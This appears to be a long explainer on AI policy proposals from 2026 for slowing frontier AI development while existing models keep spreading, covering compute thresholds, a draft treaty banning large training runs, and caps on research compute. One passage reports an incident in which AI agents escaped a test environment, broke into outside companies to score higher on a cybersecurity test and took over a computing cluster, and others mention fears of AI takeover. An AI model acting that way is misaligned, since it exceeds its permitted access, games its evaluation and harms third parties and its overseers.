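# Slowing AI Progress While AI Continues to Spread: Policy Tools and Their Limits

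## What does it mean to slow AI progress while AI keeps spreading?

Artificial intelligence can advance when developers build models with abilities that no earlier model had, or when people find more uses for existing models. In the second half of 2026, several think tanks and researchers, along with the head of one leading AI company, argued for delaying stronger models while people keep using existing ones, perhaps more than before. It is an open question whether delaying new models would also slow the spread of existing ones, since the same companies develop and deploy them with much the same staff and chips.

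### Frontier and diffusion

The *frontier* is the set of the most capable AI models at a given time. It includes models that a company runs internally but has not released, so a rule about what the public can buy may not affect the frontier.

*Diffusion*, the spread of a technology, is a looser term that covers several kinds of change. More people may use an existing model, or the same people may use it for more tasks. The same ability may become cheaper to use as developers learn to run a model on fewer chips or match its performance with a smaller one. Other developers may also reproduce the ability by doing the research themselves, stealing the model's files, or using *distillation*, which is training one model on the outputs of another.

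The proposals are meant to protect wider use of AI and obstruct the copying of models. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes diffusion in an August 2026 report as putting chips and skilled people into running existing models and building new applications. In the same report, it urges US agencies to help companies stop foreign rivals from distilling their models. The AI Futures Project argued in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), a set of proposals for domestic regulation, that a slower American frontier would also leave Chinese companies with less to distill or steal. Because the proposals treat wider use and copying differently, it is clearer to use "diffusion" only for wider access, greater use and lower prices, and not for copying.

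Slowing AI research can conflict with making AI cheaper, though none of these proposals aims to keep it expensive. The AI Futures Project lists continued gains in how efficiently models run as one of the main pitfalls of a halt to research, presumably because whatever makes a model cheaper for customers also makes it cheaper to use in further research. Copying can also benefit users. When a developer releases an *open-weight model*, whose numerical parameters anyone can download and run, the public gains a cheap tool, but rivals and attackers also gain its capabilities.

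### One pool of chips

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, its *weights*, and *training* is the process that sets them. The developer repeatedly gives the model text, code or practice problems, measures how far its answers fall short and adjusts the weights to improve the answers. *Inference* is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. *Capabilities research* is the work of making models stronger, which includes small experiments, failed runs and producing training data as well as the final training run.

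All of this needs *compute*, or computing power, and a company can move much of its compute from one job to another. A chip that is running an experiment can't serve customers at the same time. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe an example company that puts 64% of its compute into capabilities research and 19% into serving customers. Most of the rest runs safeguards and other research or sits idle. In their slowed-down version, capabilities research gets 19% and serving customers gets 51%.

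That arithmetic is the main reason to think AI progress can be slowed without slowing its spread. If a rule takes chips away from research, the obvious way to earn money from them is to serve more customers, so slower progress might even speed up diffusion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (July 2026), expects greater diffusion and higher sales if companies shift some resources into safety work.

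The division between training and inference is not clean, because a company also runs inference when its own models write its code and generate its training data. A limit on training alone would not cover this use, and a rule that favored all inference would encourage it. The AI Futures Project therefore counts only inference for external customers.

### Pauses, caps and pacing

A *pause* stops some activity for a time. A *cap* sets a limit, for instance on the compute in one training run or on the share of a company's chips that goes to research, and allows everything below it. The aim of *pacing* is to delay the arrival of models with a given capability, without necessarily stopping development. Pauses and caps are among the ways to do this.

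Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes pacing as choosing how fast AI progresses, with room to go faster when security and public institutions can bear it. A pause, by contrast, halts progress and restarts it later, possibly from a worse position. Leicht sorts the methods of pacing into input limits (fewer chips for development), safety gates (standards a developer must meet before going further) and speed limits (a cap on progress in a given period), and would combine all three in sequence. Leicht also complains that "no one knows what that means" when politicians and companies speak of pacing, which lets opponents attack measures nobody wants and supporters promise benefits that no actual mechanism would deliver.

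The complaint is fair, because the categories do overlap. The AI Futures Project's simplest option would require companies to use all of their compute to serve outside customers. Every chip might stay in use, but the group itself says this amounts to a pause on capabilities. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, August 2026), a shorter version of the Institute for Progress report, warns of an accidental pause. Without better technology for checking what chips are doing, it says, pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing". A government that cannot tell permitted research from forbidden research has few options besides stopping both.

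### From differential development to the 2026 letter

The idea of slowing one technology while speeding up another is older than today's AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it *differential technological development* in 2002. In *Existential Risks*, he was pessimistic about bans because somebody will probably develop any technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban is good enough for some dangers, such as Bostrom's example of ozone-destroying chemicals. But if a machine can copy itself in the wild, a single breach could be fatal. Societies can still influence the rate and order in which technologies appear, so that vaccines come before biological weapons and defenses before the attacks they are meant to stop.

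The argument does not carry over to AI unchanged. Bostrom was most pessimistic about technologies that need no rare materials or large plants. Training frontier models takes huge numbers of specialized chips in large data centers, so it is easier to find and regulate. Bostrom was also comparing different technologies, while the 2026 proposals distinguish existing AI models from the next ones. And in 2002 he listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the things to promote, reasoning that it could help with other dangers.

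By March 2023, part of the debate had turned the other way. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter already distinguished progress from use. It said it did not mean "a pause on AI development in general", called for research to make existing systems safer and more accurate, and described a long "AI summer" in which society would enjoy the systems it had. In the terms above, it proposed a pause with a ceiling, since work below the level of GPT-4 could continue.

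No coordinated pause followed. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, still thinks the idea made little sense at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so safety researchers had little to study. He thinks they have plenty to study in today's models.

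*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a later letter dated July, was signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories say the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They argue that nobody can predict how much this would speed up progress, but that capabilities might grow faster than people can understand or control them, so society may need the option to buy time. In their view, competition deters every company and country from slowing down alone, and the means of slowing down together do not exist. They therefore ask the US government to back joint work among countries on the technical means and institutions needed to pace automated AI development.

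The letter is a request for the ability to slow down, not, as Mowshowitz stresses, a request to slow down now. This distinction let people sign even if they disagreed about how large the danger is or when to act. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls the same preparatory work "building the brakes". Building a broad coalition made the letter less precise. Fortune (2026) described its language as careful and slightly vague, and the letter doesn't mention keeping existing models in use, so those who took up the idea of pacing had to add that part themselves.

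### Why slow the frontier now?

*Automated AI research*, also called recursive self-improvement, is the use of AI models to develop stronger AI models. Advocates of slowing AI progress fear a loop in which each generation of models builds the next faster than people can test it. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress reviewed the evidence and found real support for the automation part of this scenario. The length of the software tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every seven months. In one Anthropic project on an open problem in AI safety, the company's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar amount of time. In a simple forecast, METR, a research organization that tests AI models, projected that more than 99% of AI research tasks would be automated by 2032.

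It was much less certain whether automation was already making AI improve faster. Anthropic's tests showed a steeper trend starting with its Mythos models, but the research group Epoch AI, measuring independently, had found no recent speed-up as of August. A month later, Amodei wrote that progress had become drastically faster since roughly the summer. The Institute for Progress also acknowledges that full automation might only sustain the current trend, for example if data runs short. The case for preparing to slow down therefore depends more on a forecast than on a speed-up that outsiders have measured.

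The other motive is an incident that OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, a week before the letter. Its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and reached the open internet. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to the Institute for Progress, they had also taken over one of OpenAI's computing clusters. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. He later said that the world may have to pace AI development so that society can harden itself against new capabilities.

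Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Amodei worries that a more capable group of agents behaving the same way might, within six to twelve months, be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That is one executive's judgment, and no test establishes it. The fact that the models were unreleased matters more for policy. Restrictions on public access would not have prevented the break-in, because the danger arose during the company's internal testing.

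### What advocates mean by pacing

The Institute for Progress proposes slowing automated AI research only if it crosses a risk threshold. Experts would first specify which kinds of this research are likely to pose severe risks, and set the thresholds. If a company's work crossed one, the government would give it reasons to move chips and staff away from that work. The company could use them for diffusion, which means serving customers and building applications, or for research that makes further automation safer, either by improving the models or by making society more resilient to them. Even then, the institute says, AI might improve much faster than it does today. The policy's effect depends on where the thresholds lie, but the institute does not set them. It asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to work them out with industry and outside experts.

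The AI Futures Project defines pacing as moderating when AI above a specified level of capability appears in a country or in the world. Amodei defines it as companies taking enough time to align their models (make them reliably behave as intended) and safeguard them before moving on, with outside evaluators confirming that they have done so. Under his definition, training and technical progress continue.

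These definitions can conflict when applied to the same case. If a company moves half of its research chips to customers, then finds better methods and reaches the next level of capability on schedule, it has done what the Institute for Progress asks for, but it has not paced AI progress as the AI Futures Project defines pacing. If the next model instead arrives a year late and the company has spent none of that year on safety, the date has moved but the company has not met Amodei's condition.

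Proposals to slow AI progress also differ greatly in how much they would slow it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and prefers speed limits, including a legally required wait before a new model may help to improve the next. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, cites Reuters for the length of that wait, 60 to 90 days. Lifland (2026), responding for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that AI research should pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks an international agreement. The two disagree mainly about how long it takes to make AI safe. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level requires many years of slowdown, whereas Amodei believes that even one or two extra years, well used, could greatly reduce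 the danger.

### Why let use continue?

Nearly all of these writers want the benefits of AI, some of which existing models can already provide. The Institute for Progress sees huge value in spreading existing capabilities more widely. Leicht hopes that slower progress will let defenders catch up while diffusion continues, so that those who protect computer networks have had time with one generation of models before attackers get the next. Safety researchers also need current models to study. The Institute for Progress fears that a frightened public will otherwise demand a cruder policy, such as a ban on AI data centers, which would hold back both research and ordinary use.

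The Institute's five criteria for policy in the near term reflect these concerns. A measure should:

1. target only development work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the diffusion of existing capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely;
4. avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage;
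5. avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse.

A measure could satisfy all five without slowing frontier progress, because none of them requires a delay. The AI Futures Project's definition adds the date at which a given capability arrives. Both progress and diffusion have to be compared with what would have happened without the measure, since AI use may still be growing, but more slowly than it would have. A policy tool therefore separates progress from diffusion if, compared with what would have happened without it, capability milestones arrive later and people's use of AI is not much lower.

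## Can a limit on training leave existing models in use?

A finished model runs without further training, so a government could forbid new training runs above a certain size while people keep using every existing model. No government has done this yet. The European Union and several US states have written rules for developers of very large models, but these require disclosure and precautions and still allow companies to train. One detailed draft of a ban contains much more than a size limit, because better methods keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires.

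### Thresholds that trigger duties

Laws measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that a computer carries out. A single Nvidia H100, the AI chip that policy writers use as a unit, would need about 320 years at its rated speed to perform 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros). A *compute threshold* is a number of FLOP above which a legal duty or a ban applies. Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but a developer has to plan how much compute to use before training begins, so a regulator can act on it in advance.

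The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Developers must count the compute used in the original training run and in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law puts developers with annual revenue above $500 million in a separate class, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains, so that compliance falls mainly on the largest companies.

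New York's legislature first passed a different test, which combined 10^26 FLOP with more than $100 million in compute costs. The final version follows California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, and according to the law firm Davis Polk, it takes effect on January 1, 2027. An Illinois law that takes effect the same day is the first to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

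AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as being about transparency, safety plans and incident reports. A company may train a model at ten times California's threshold, provided it publishes and reports what the law requires. Such thresholds have almost no effect on users and hardly delay frontier development. They would still be useful to a government that later wanted a ban, since they establish a legal definition of a frontier model and a practice of counting training compute.

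Congress may override the state laws. A House draft from June 2026 would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), a Senate draft from September would also override them, but would let the federal government block unsafe models.

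### A draft ban

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban large training runs, with a commentary on each article. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organization that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. They want the ban to last until somebody can build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead the signatories, if they could agree to do so, and a shared technical body would do the daily work. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but they settled on limiting training compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

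| Training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developer reports code, data and expected compute; US and Chinese inspectors approve in writing; only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Above 10^23 FLOP of further training on a finished model | Forbidden |

These limits are low. The ban on new training starts at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) counts about 30 models above 10^25. The proposal presents its numbers as guesses, set low on purpose to leave room for better methods. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the United States and other powers scrap dozens of large warships. The comparison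 overstates the loss to AI users, since nobody would have to scrap a model.

The treaty would enforce its limits by monitoring chips. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to declare it and place it in a monitored facility within 120 days. Large data centers would stay in place and in private hands, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger center and use it remotely. Under the proposal's assumptions, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so someone with an undeclared cluster could quickly complete a training run that should have been reported, but would need far longer to complete a banned one.

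The draft would also restrict research into training methods that would significantly raise general capability or sharply cut the compute needed to achieve it, techniques for spreading one training run across scattered sites, and the design of more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and industrial automation, would stay legal. The technical body could also approve larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as self-driving cars.

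Signatories could keep running their existing models, and the proposal lists the existing versions of ChatGPT as a legitimate use. With the inspectors' approval, companies could also adapt old models to new tasks, using up to 10^23 FLOP of further training. A thousand H100s would do that much training in little more than a day.

People's use of AI might still grow under this treaty, but less than it otherwise would. Owners would have to switch off any group of chips whose activity inspectors could not establish. The treaty's governing council could cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year, allowing only for replacements and "modest expansion for approved applications". The limits on research also cover chip design and the algorithms used to run models, so the cost of using AI would probably fall more slowly.

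### Why training is easier to restrict than use

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run the trained model, according to *The Closing Window*, an August paper by Barnett (2026), who helped write the treaty. A data center with 100,000 chips is hard to hide because it is large and draws a lot of power. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites a tenth of that size, but they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100 chips.

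Trained models are hard to control partly because they are easy to copy. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers routinely make many copies during training, across different chips and at successive stages. Even if a company deleted a dangerous model, it would have no way to prove to a rival government that every copy was gone. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. If governments let somebody train a dangerous model, they would have to watch every cluster that could run it, including very small ones. Barnett therefore thinks it is far easier to prevent the training.

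If existing models are harmless, inspectors can concentrate on the big sites where training happens and leave ordinary users alone. Barnett also sees a political benefit, because the more people and companies depend on AI, the more they would resist a policy that took it away. A government that leaves existing services running would therefore face less opposition.

A few chips can run one copy of a model, but a company that answers millions of customers, or sets thousands of AI agents to work on research, needs large data centers, which inspectors could find. Small clusters matter most for harms that one copy could help cause, such as the design of a biological weapon. They matter less for automated AI research, at least as long as useful research takes many copies working for a long time.

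Everything so far assumes that existing models are safe to leave running. Barnett's broad definition of a catastrophically dangerous model covers any model that could substantially help to develop a more harmful one, or that somebody could modify to do so. In August 2026 Barnett still placed existing models outside this definition. The 2025 commentary was more tentative, saying that existing models did not "obviously seem capable enough" to advance superintelligence much merely by running. That judgment looks weaker now that Anthropic's models have outperformed human researchers in the project that the Institute for Progress reviewed. One project does not prove that today's models can build their successors. But if the best of them meet Barnett's definition, the treaty's logic implies that inspectors should monitor how people use them, and existing models would remain available only under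 supervision.

### How better methods wear a threshold down

*Algorithmic progress* means better methods that reach the same capability with less compute. Estimates collected by Barnett range from a 3-fold to a 60-fold reduction in compute per year. A fixed compute threshold therefore offers less protection each year, because a developer can train a stronger model without exceeding it.

Suppose a dangerous model takes *C* FLOP to train today and better methods divide that requirement by *r* each year, so that after *t* years it is *C*/*r*^*t*. A ban on training runs above *T* FLOP stops working once the requirement has fallen to *T*, which takes log(*C*/*T*) ÷ log(*r*) years. If *T* is 100 times below today's requirement, the ban works for about 4.2 years at the slow rate of improvement and 1.1 years at the fast rate.

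| Ban sits below today's requirement by a factor of | Margin at 3-fold a year | Margin at 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 years | 0.6 years |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 1.7 years |

Tightening the ban by lowering its threshold has limited benefit. Each tenfold cut gives about two more years at the slow rate and less than seven more months at the fast rate, while restricting many more developers who pose no danger.

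Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs today, so a government can't work out the size of the margin or use the table to tell how long it has. The yearly rates also come from a period when researchers could experiment and publish freely, and a ban with limits on research would presumably lower them. But progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, cut the compute requirement 7.2-fold by itself. They equate this with about two years of progress at the 3-fold rate, arriving with little warning.

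The limit on undeclared clusters would have to shrink as well. If it shrank 3-fold a year, a limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year, about two after two years, and less than one after three. By then, inspectors would have to monitor consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could do this and think it would be wrong to try. Barnett thinks control through compute would probably fail altogether if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

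The same progress would help users, because under a fixed threshold companies could legally train better small models every year, and the public would get more from the same hardware. The ban would therefore let AI keep spreading, but for the same reason it would eventually fail to hold back the frontier.

### How much compute does it take to find a better method?

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a limit on compute might also slow algorithmic progress and make the threshold last longer. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, checked this against 36 past innovations that went into two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or into their predecessors. All 36 concern *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, and they range from changes in a model's architecture to ways of dividing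 the work among many chips. For each innovation, Barnett estimated from the original paper the total FLOP of the experiments and the combined speed of the researchers' chips.

Some of these inventions needed little compute. The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight long-outdated chips. Other ideas required fast hardware, but only briefly. ZeRO, a technique for training a large model across many chips, took a negligible number of operations on hardware about as fast as 50 H100s. Nine of the 36 innovations needed negligible FLOP, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which researchers can test without training a whole model.

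Barnett then applied two kinds of cap to the list. A *FLOP cap* limits the operations that a researcher or company may perform in a given period, such as a month. A *hardware cap* limits the combined speed of the chips they may own and use. About half of the innovations would still have been possible under either a FLOP cap equal to the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 or a hardware cap of eight H100s. Both caps are extremely tight by current standards, and Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

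Eight H100s is half of what the draft treaty would let anyone keep undeclared, and the transformer experiments used 1/250 of the compute at which it would require reporting. Under compute limits alone, a small team could have invented the transformer, the most important design in modern AI, without telling anyone.

The study could underestimate or overestimate how many innovations a cap would have blocked. Published papers leave out failed experiments and often the later tests at full scale, so inventions took more compute than the papers report, and a cap might have blocked more of them. But researchers who are short of compute would waste less of it, run their chips for longer and choose ideas that need less, so a cap might also have blocked fewer. The sample excludes innovations that closed companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have kept secret, as well as those from later stages of training.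 The study also counts all innovations equally, regardless of how much each one improved AI. If the half that needed the most compute produced most of the gains, caps would work better than a simple count would indicate, although at least the transformer would have been possible under both caps.

Caps may also become more effective with time. The compute used in experiments for each innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed negligible FLOP. If that continues, the median innovation of 2028 will take around 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware used will equal about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress, even though they would be only 10 to 100 times below what companies used to train frontier models in 2025.

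### Gains after the initial training run

Developers keep improving a model after pre-training, in a stage called *post-training*. This often involves reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to good answers. As of 2025, post-training generally took much less compute than pre-training, though companies were using more and more compute for reinforcement learning. A threshold that counts only pre-training would miss post-training. It would also encourage companies to do more of it, because a company barred from training a larger model has good reason to improve the one it has.

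The draft treaty treats any training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training and forbids such training above 10^23 FLOP. The definition applies to a training run, so a developer might split the work into several smaller runs to stay under the limit, unless the technical body adds them together. California's law, which imposes duties rather than a ban, counts the compute for the original run and all later changes together.

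Other gains require no training. *Reasoning models* work through a problem in steps before they answer, and they tend to do better when the operator gives them more computing time. This doesn't change the model's weights, so a ban on training can't stop an old model from improving this way. Barnett accepts that governments might then have to monitor inference. But if dangerous results take a great deal of computing time, only large clusters could produce them, and inspectors would already be monitoring those under the treaty.

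Proposals to move chips from research to customers have the same side effect. The extra chips can serve more users, or they can give existing users longer and better answers. In the second case, the most a person can get done with AI keeps rising even without a new model.

### Lower thresholds, fuller counts and limits on research

The obvious remedy for erosion is to lower the threshold as methods improve. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could do this at once if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council approved it, and the United States and China would each have a veto. Under California's milder arrangement, the state's Department of Technology may advise the legislature on whom the law should cover, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

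Lowering the threshold lets the ban keep up with the danger, but the burden on ordinary developers grows quickly. If the threshold has to fall 3-fold a year, a ban that starts at 10^24 FLOP would reach 10^22 in a little over four years. At 60-fold a year, it would get there in about 13 months. Sixteen H100s can do 10^22 FLOP of computation in a week, and that level was chosen for the treaty as one that hobbyists would not cross by accident.

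Counting all training, as California does, is easier to defend because it removes the incentive to shift work from pre-training to later stages and places no burden on users. But it doesn't limit longer inference or stop methods from improving.

Only limits on research address the cause of the erosion. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some of these limits to restrain AI for more than a few months. Under the draft treaty, states would have to monitor some restricted research and prohibit the rest. Each country would set up an agency to explain the rules to researchers and penalize violations, and inspectors could interview people who used to work in restricted fields. Monitored training runs could use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence of forbidden research.

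Scher and colleagues believe this is feasible partly because so few people do the work. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps several hundred of whom are critical to frontier development. The wider field is much bigger, with some 70,000 people attending the main conferences. They also admit that a handful of researchers with common hardware could pursue a different approach to machine intelligence without anyone noticing.

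They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and defend it only as a necessity. Their closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even in private hands. Whether that is compatible with free speech remains unsettled, because in 1979 the government dropped the case that might have decided it. The line between forbidden research and ordinary product improvement would also be harder to draw for AI, because methods that make AI cheaper to train or run have many civilian customers, while nuclear weapons designers had few.

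Automated AI research weakens these limits further. Interviews and employment records show what people are doing, but they are of little use if models do the research. Inspectors would then have to distinguish a model's work for customers from its work on its successor.

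## Can the research behind stronger models be slowed while customers are served?

A regulator can restrict the chips and AI models a company uses for research without deciding which research methods to forbid. Under proposals from the second half of 2026, a company would have to reserve a minimum share of its compute for customers, keep capabilities research below a maximum share, or wait some weeks or months before using a new model to develop the next one. These rules would apply inside the company, and customers could keep the models they have.

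### Reserving chips for customers

In the AI Futures Project's example of a *minimum customer share*, a company must use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That leaves at most 5% for capabilities research. The company in Larsen and Dean's example uses only 19% of its compute to serve customers, so it would have to increase that share 3.7-fold. Idle chips wouldn't count toward the 70%, so the company would need to find buyers for the extra capacity, cutting prices if necessary.

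A 100% customer share amounts to a pause, since any chip not serving customers must sit idle. The AI Futures Project would use this as a stopgap, because a government could impose it with little preparation. Companies that saw it coming might generate and stockpile training data beforehand. A strict 100% share also leaves no chips for safety research. The group would like to exempt that work but expects regulators to have trouble keeping capabilities research out of the exemption.

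Even at 70%, serving customers can feed back into research. A company might sell access to a friendly firm, which uses the model to generate training data, grades the results and sends them back. Or the company might train its next model on records of its customers' use. The AI Futures Project would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customer data. The ban on customer data might leave users with somewhat worse products, since developers presumably learn from those records where their products fail.

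Leicht thinks such limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but finds them fairly easy to game. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, drew attention to the idea by suggesting that Meta might move compute from research to inference. Leicht adds that cynics might attribute his suggestion to Meta being better at deploying mediocre products than at making breakthroughs.

### Safety research that competitors can read

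A company that must devote a quarter of its chips to safety has an incentive to describe its ordinary research as safety research. A regulator would struggle to disprove this, because the company knows far more about the work and most research probably contributes to both safety and stronger models.

The AI Futures Project proposes making the company publish the results and, with some exceptions, the code. A company that used these chips for capabilities research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with all its competitors. Auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published the work, which is easier than judging what the work was for.

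Requiring publication can also make the research less useful. The safety of a company's newest model is best studied on that model, with the company's own code, and a company won't want to do that if it must reveal how the model works. The group would let auditors approve exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's architecture. It would first set the minimum at about 5% of compute, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of that compute on capabilities, and raise the minimum toward 25% if the arrangement worked. Companies could also meet the requirement by donating compute to outside safety organizations.

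In its forecasts, the AI Futures Project assumes that using 25% of a company's compute for published safety research advances capabilities as much as using another 5% directly for capabilities research. The company's effective share for capabilities research is then 10%, the same as under a rule that reserves at least 90% of compute for customers. The assumption could easily be wrong. Another risk is that any capabilities insight in the published work reaches foreign developers, whom an American rule doesn't bind.

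Whether giving chips to safety research delays new capabilities also depends on where the chips come from. In an economic model from *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), new capabilities arrive later if the chips come from capabilities research, but on the same dates if they come from customers.

### Capping research directly

Larsen and Dean proposed a *research-compute cap* in November 2026. It limits the compute a company can use for capabilities research and lets the company decide what to do with the rest. In their example, capabilities research falls from 64% of compute to 19%, and most of the freed chips go to customers, whose share rises to 51%. The shares for misuse monitoring and for research with little effect on capabilities each rise from 4% to 11%, and another 7% of compute stays idle.

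A small part of the compute that serves customers also counts as capabilities work, because the company trains on the results. Including the compute that serves customers in the total lowers the share for capabilities work from 66% to 20%.

Larsen and Dean deliberately define capabilities research broadly. It includes any experiment that makes models at all more capable, even if it also makes them safer, and running AI models to help with the work. This removes much of the incentive to relabel capabilities research as safety research. But if most research mixes the two, as the AI Futures Project believes, much safety work would have to compete with ordinary development for the same small allowance.

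A cap also does not guarantee that customers will be served, because a company could comply by switching chips off, though it would usually lose revenue. A government that cares about access as well as delay has some reason to add a minimum share for customers.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the *intelligence explosion*, a period of very rapid progress driven by AI that improves AI, by about a year. They don't think a year would be enough to prevent AI from taking control from humans. They want governments to use the time to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement.

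A cap requires someone to check how companies use their chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing compute allocation, and Larsen and Dean want independent auditors to verify such figures.

### Why a fixed share delays progress without freezing it

A simple example shows how cutting research compute by more than three quarters can gain only about a year.

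If the speed of research grows with the square root of its compute, four times as many chips make it twice as fast. Cutting research's share of compute from 64% to 15% would leave it with 23% of its former compute. The square root of 0.23 is 0.48, so research would run at roughly half its former speed.

Now suppose the company's total compute doubles every six months. After a year it has four times as much compute, so 15% of the new total equals 60% of the old one, close to the 64% that research originally had. Research regains its original amount of compute after 6 × log₂(64/15) months, or about 12.5 months, even though its share has stayed at 15%.

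From the day of the cut, the company always has the research compute it would otherwise have had about 12.5 months earlier. But it keeps all the models and methods it has already developed, so under these assumptions the cap delays a milestone by at most 12.5 months, and it delays the nearest ones by less. A milestone due in *t* months without the cap arrives after 12 × log₂[1 + 2.07 × (2^(*t*/12) − 1)] months with it, where 2.07 is the factor by which the cap slows research.

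| Due without the cap | Arrives with a 15% cap | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10.7 months | 4.7 months |
| 12 months | 19.4 months | 7.4 months |
| 24 months | 34.2 months | 10.2 months |
| 36 months | 47.4 months | 11.4 months |

These delays stay the same if better models speed up research, as long as the speed-up multiplies the effect of compute. The company goes through the same stages later. The square root affects how quickly the delay builds up but not its maximum, which depends on the two shares and how fast the chip supply grows. If total compute doubled every year, the maximum would be about 25 months.

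In this example, each halving of the cap adds at most six months of delay, so a maximum delay of two years requires a 4% cap and three years requires 1%. To hold research compute at its level on the first day, a regulator would have to halve the cap every six months.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) supports the same conclusion with a model in which the length of tasks AI can complete grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute grows half as fast, the exponential growth rate of task length also halves. Limiting research to a constant share of compute would lower research compute once and then let it grow as fast as before, whereas lowering the share every year would keep its growth slower. The model assumes that AI can't improve rapidly through better software alone. That assumption is contestable, and rapid improvement through software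 alone is the possibility that most worries supporters of a cap.

Customers benefit as a company's total compute grows. With the compute shares in Larsen and Dean's example, a company whose total compute grew fourfold in a year would serve customers with nearly eleven times as much compute as before under the cap, compared with four times as much without it.

### Making new models wait

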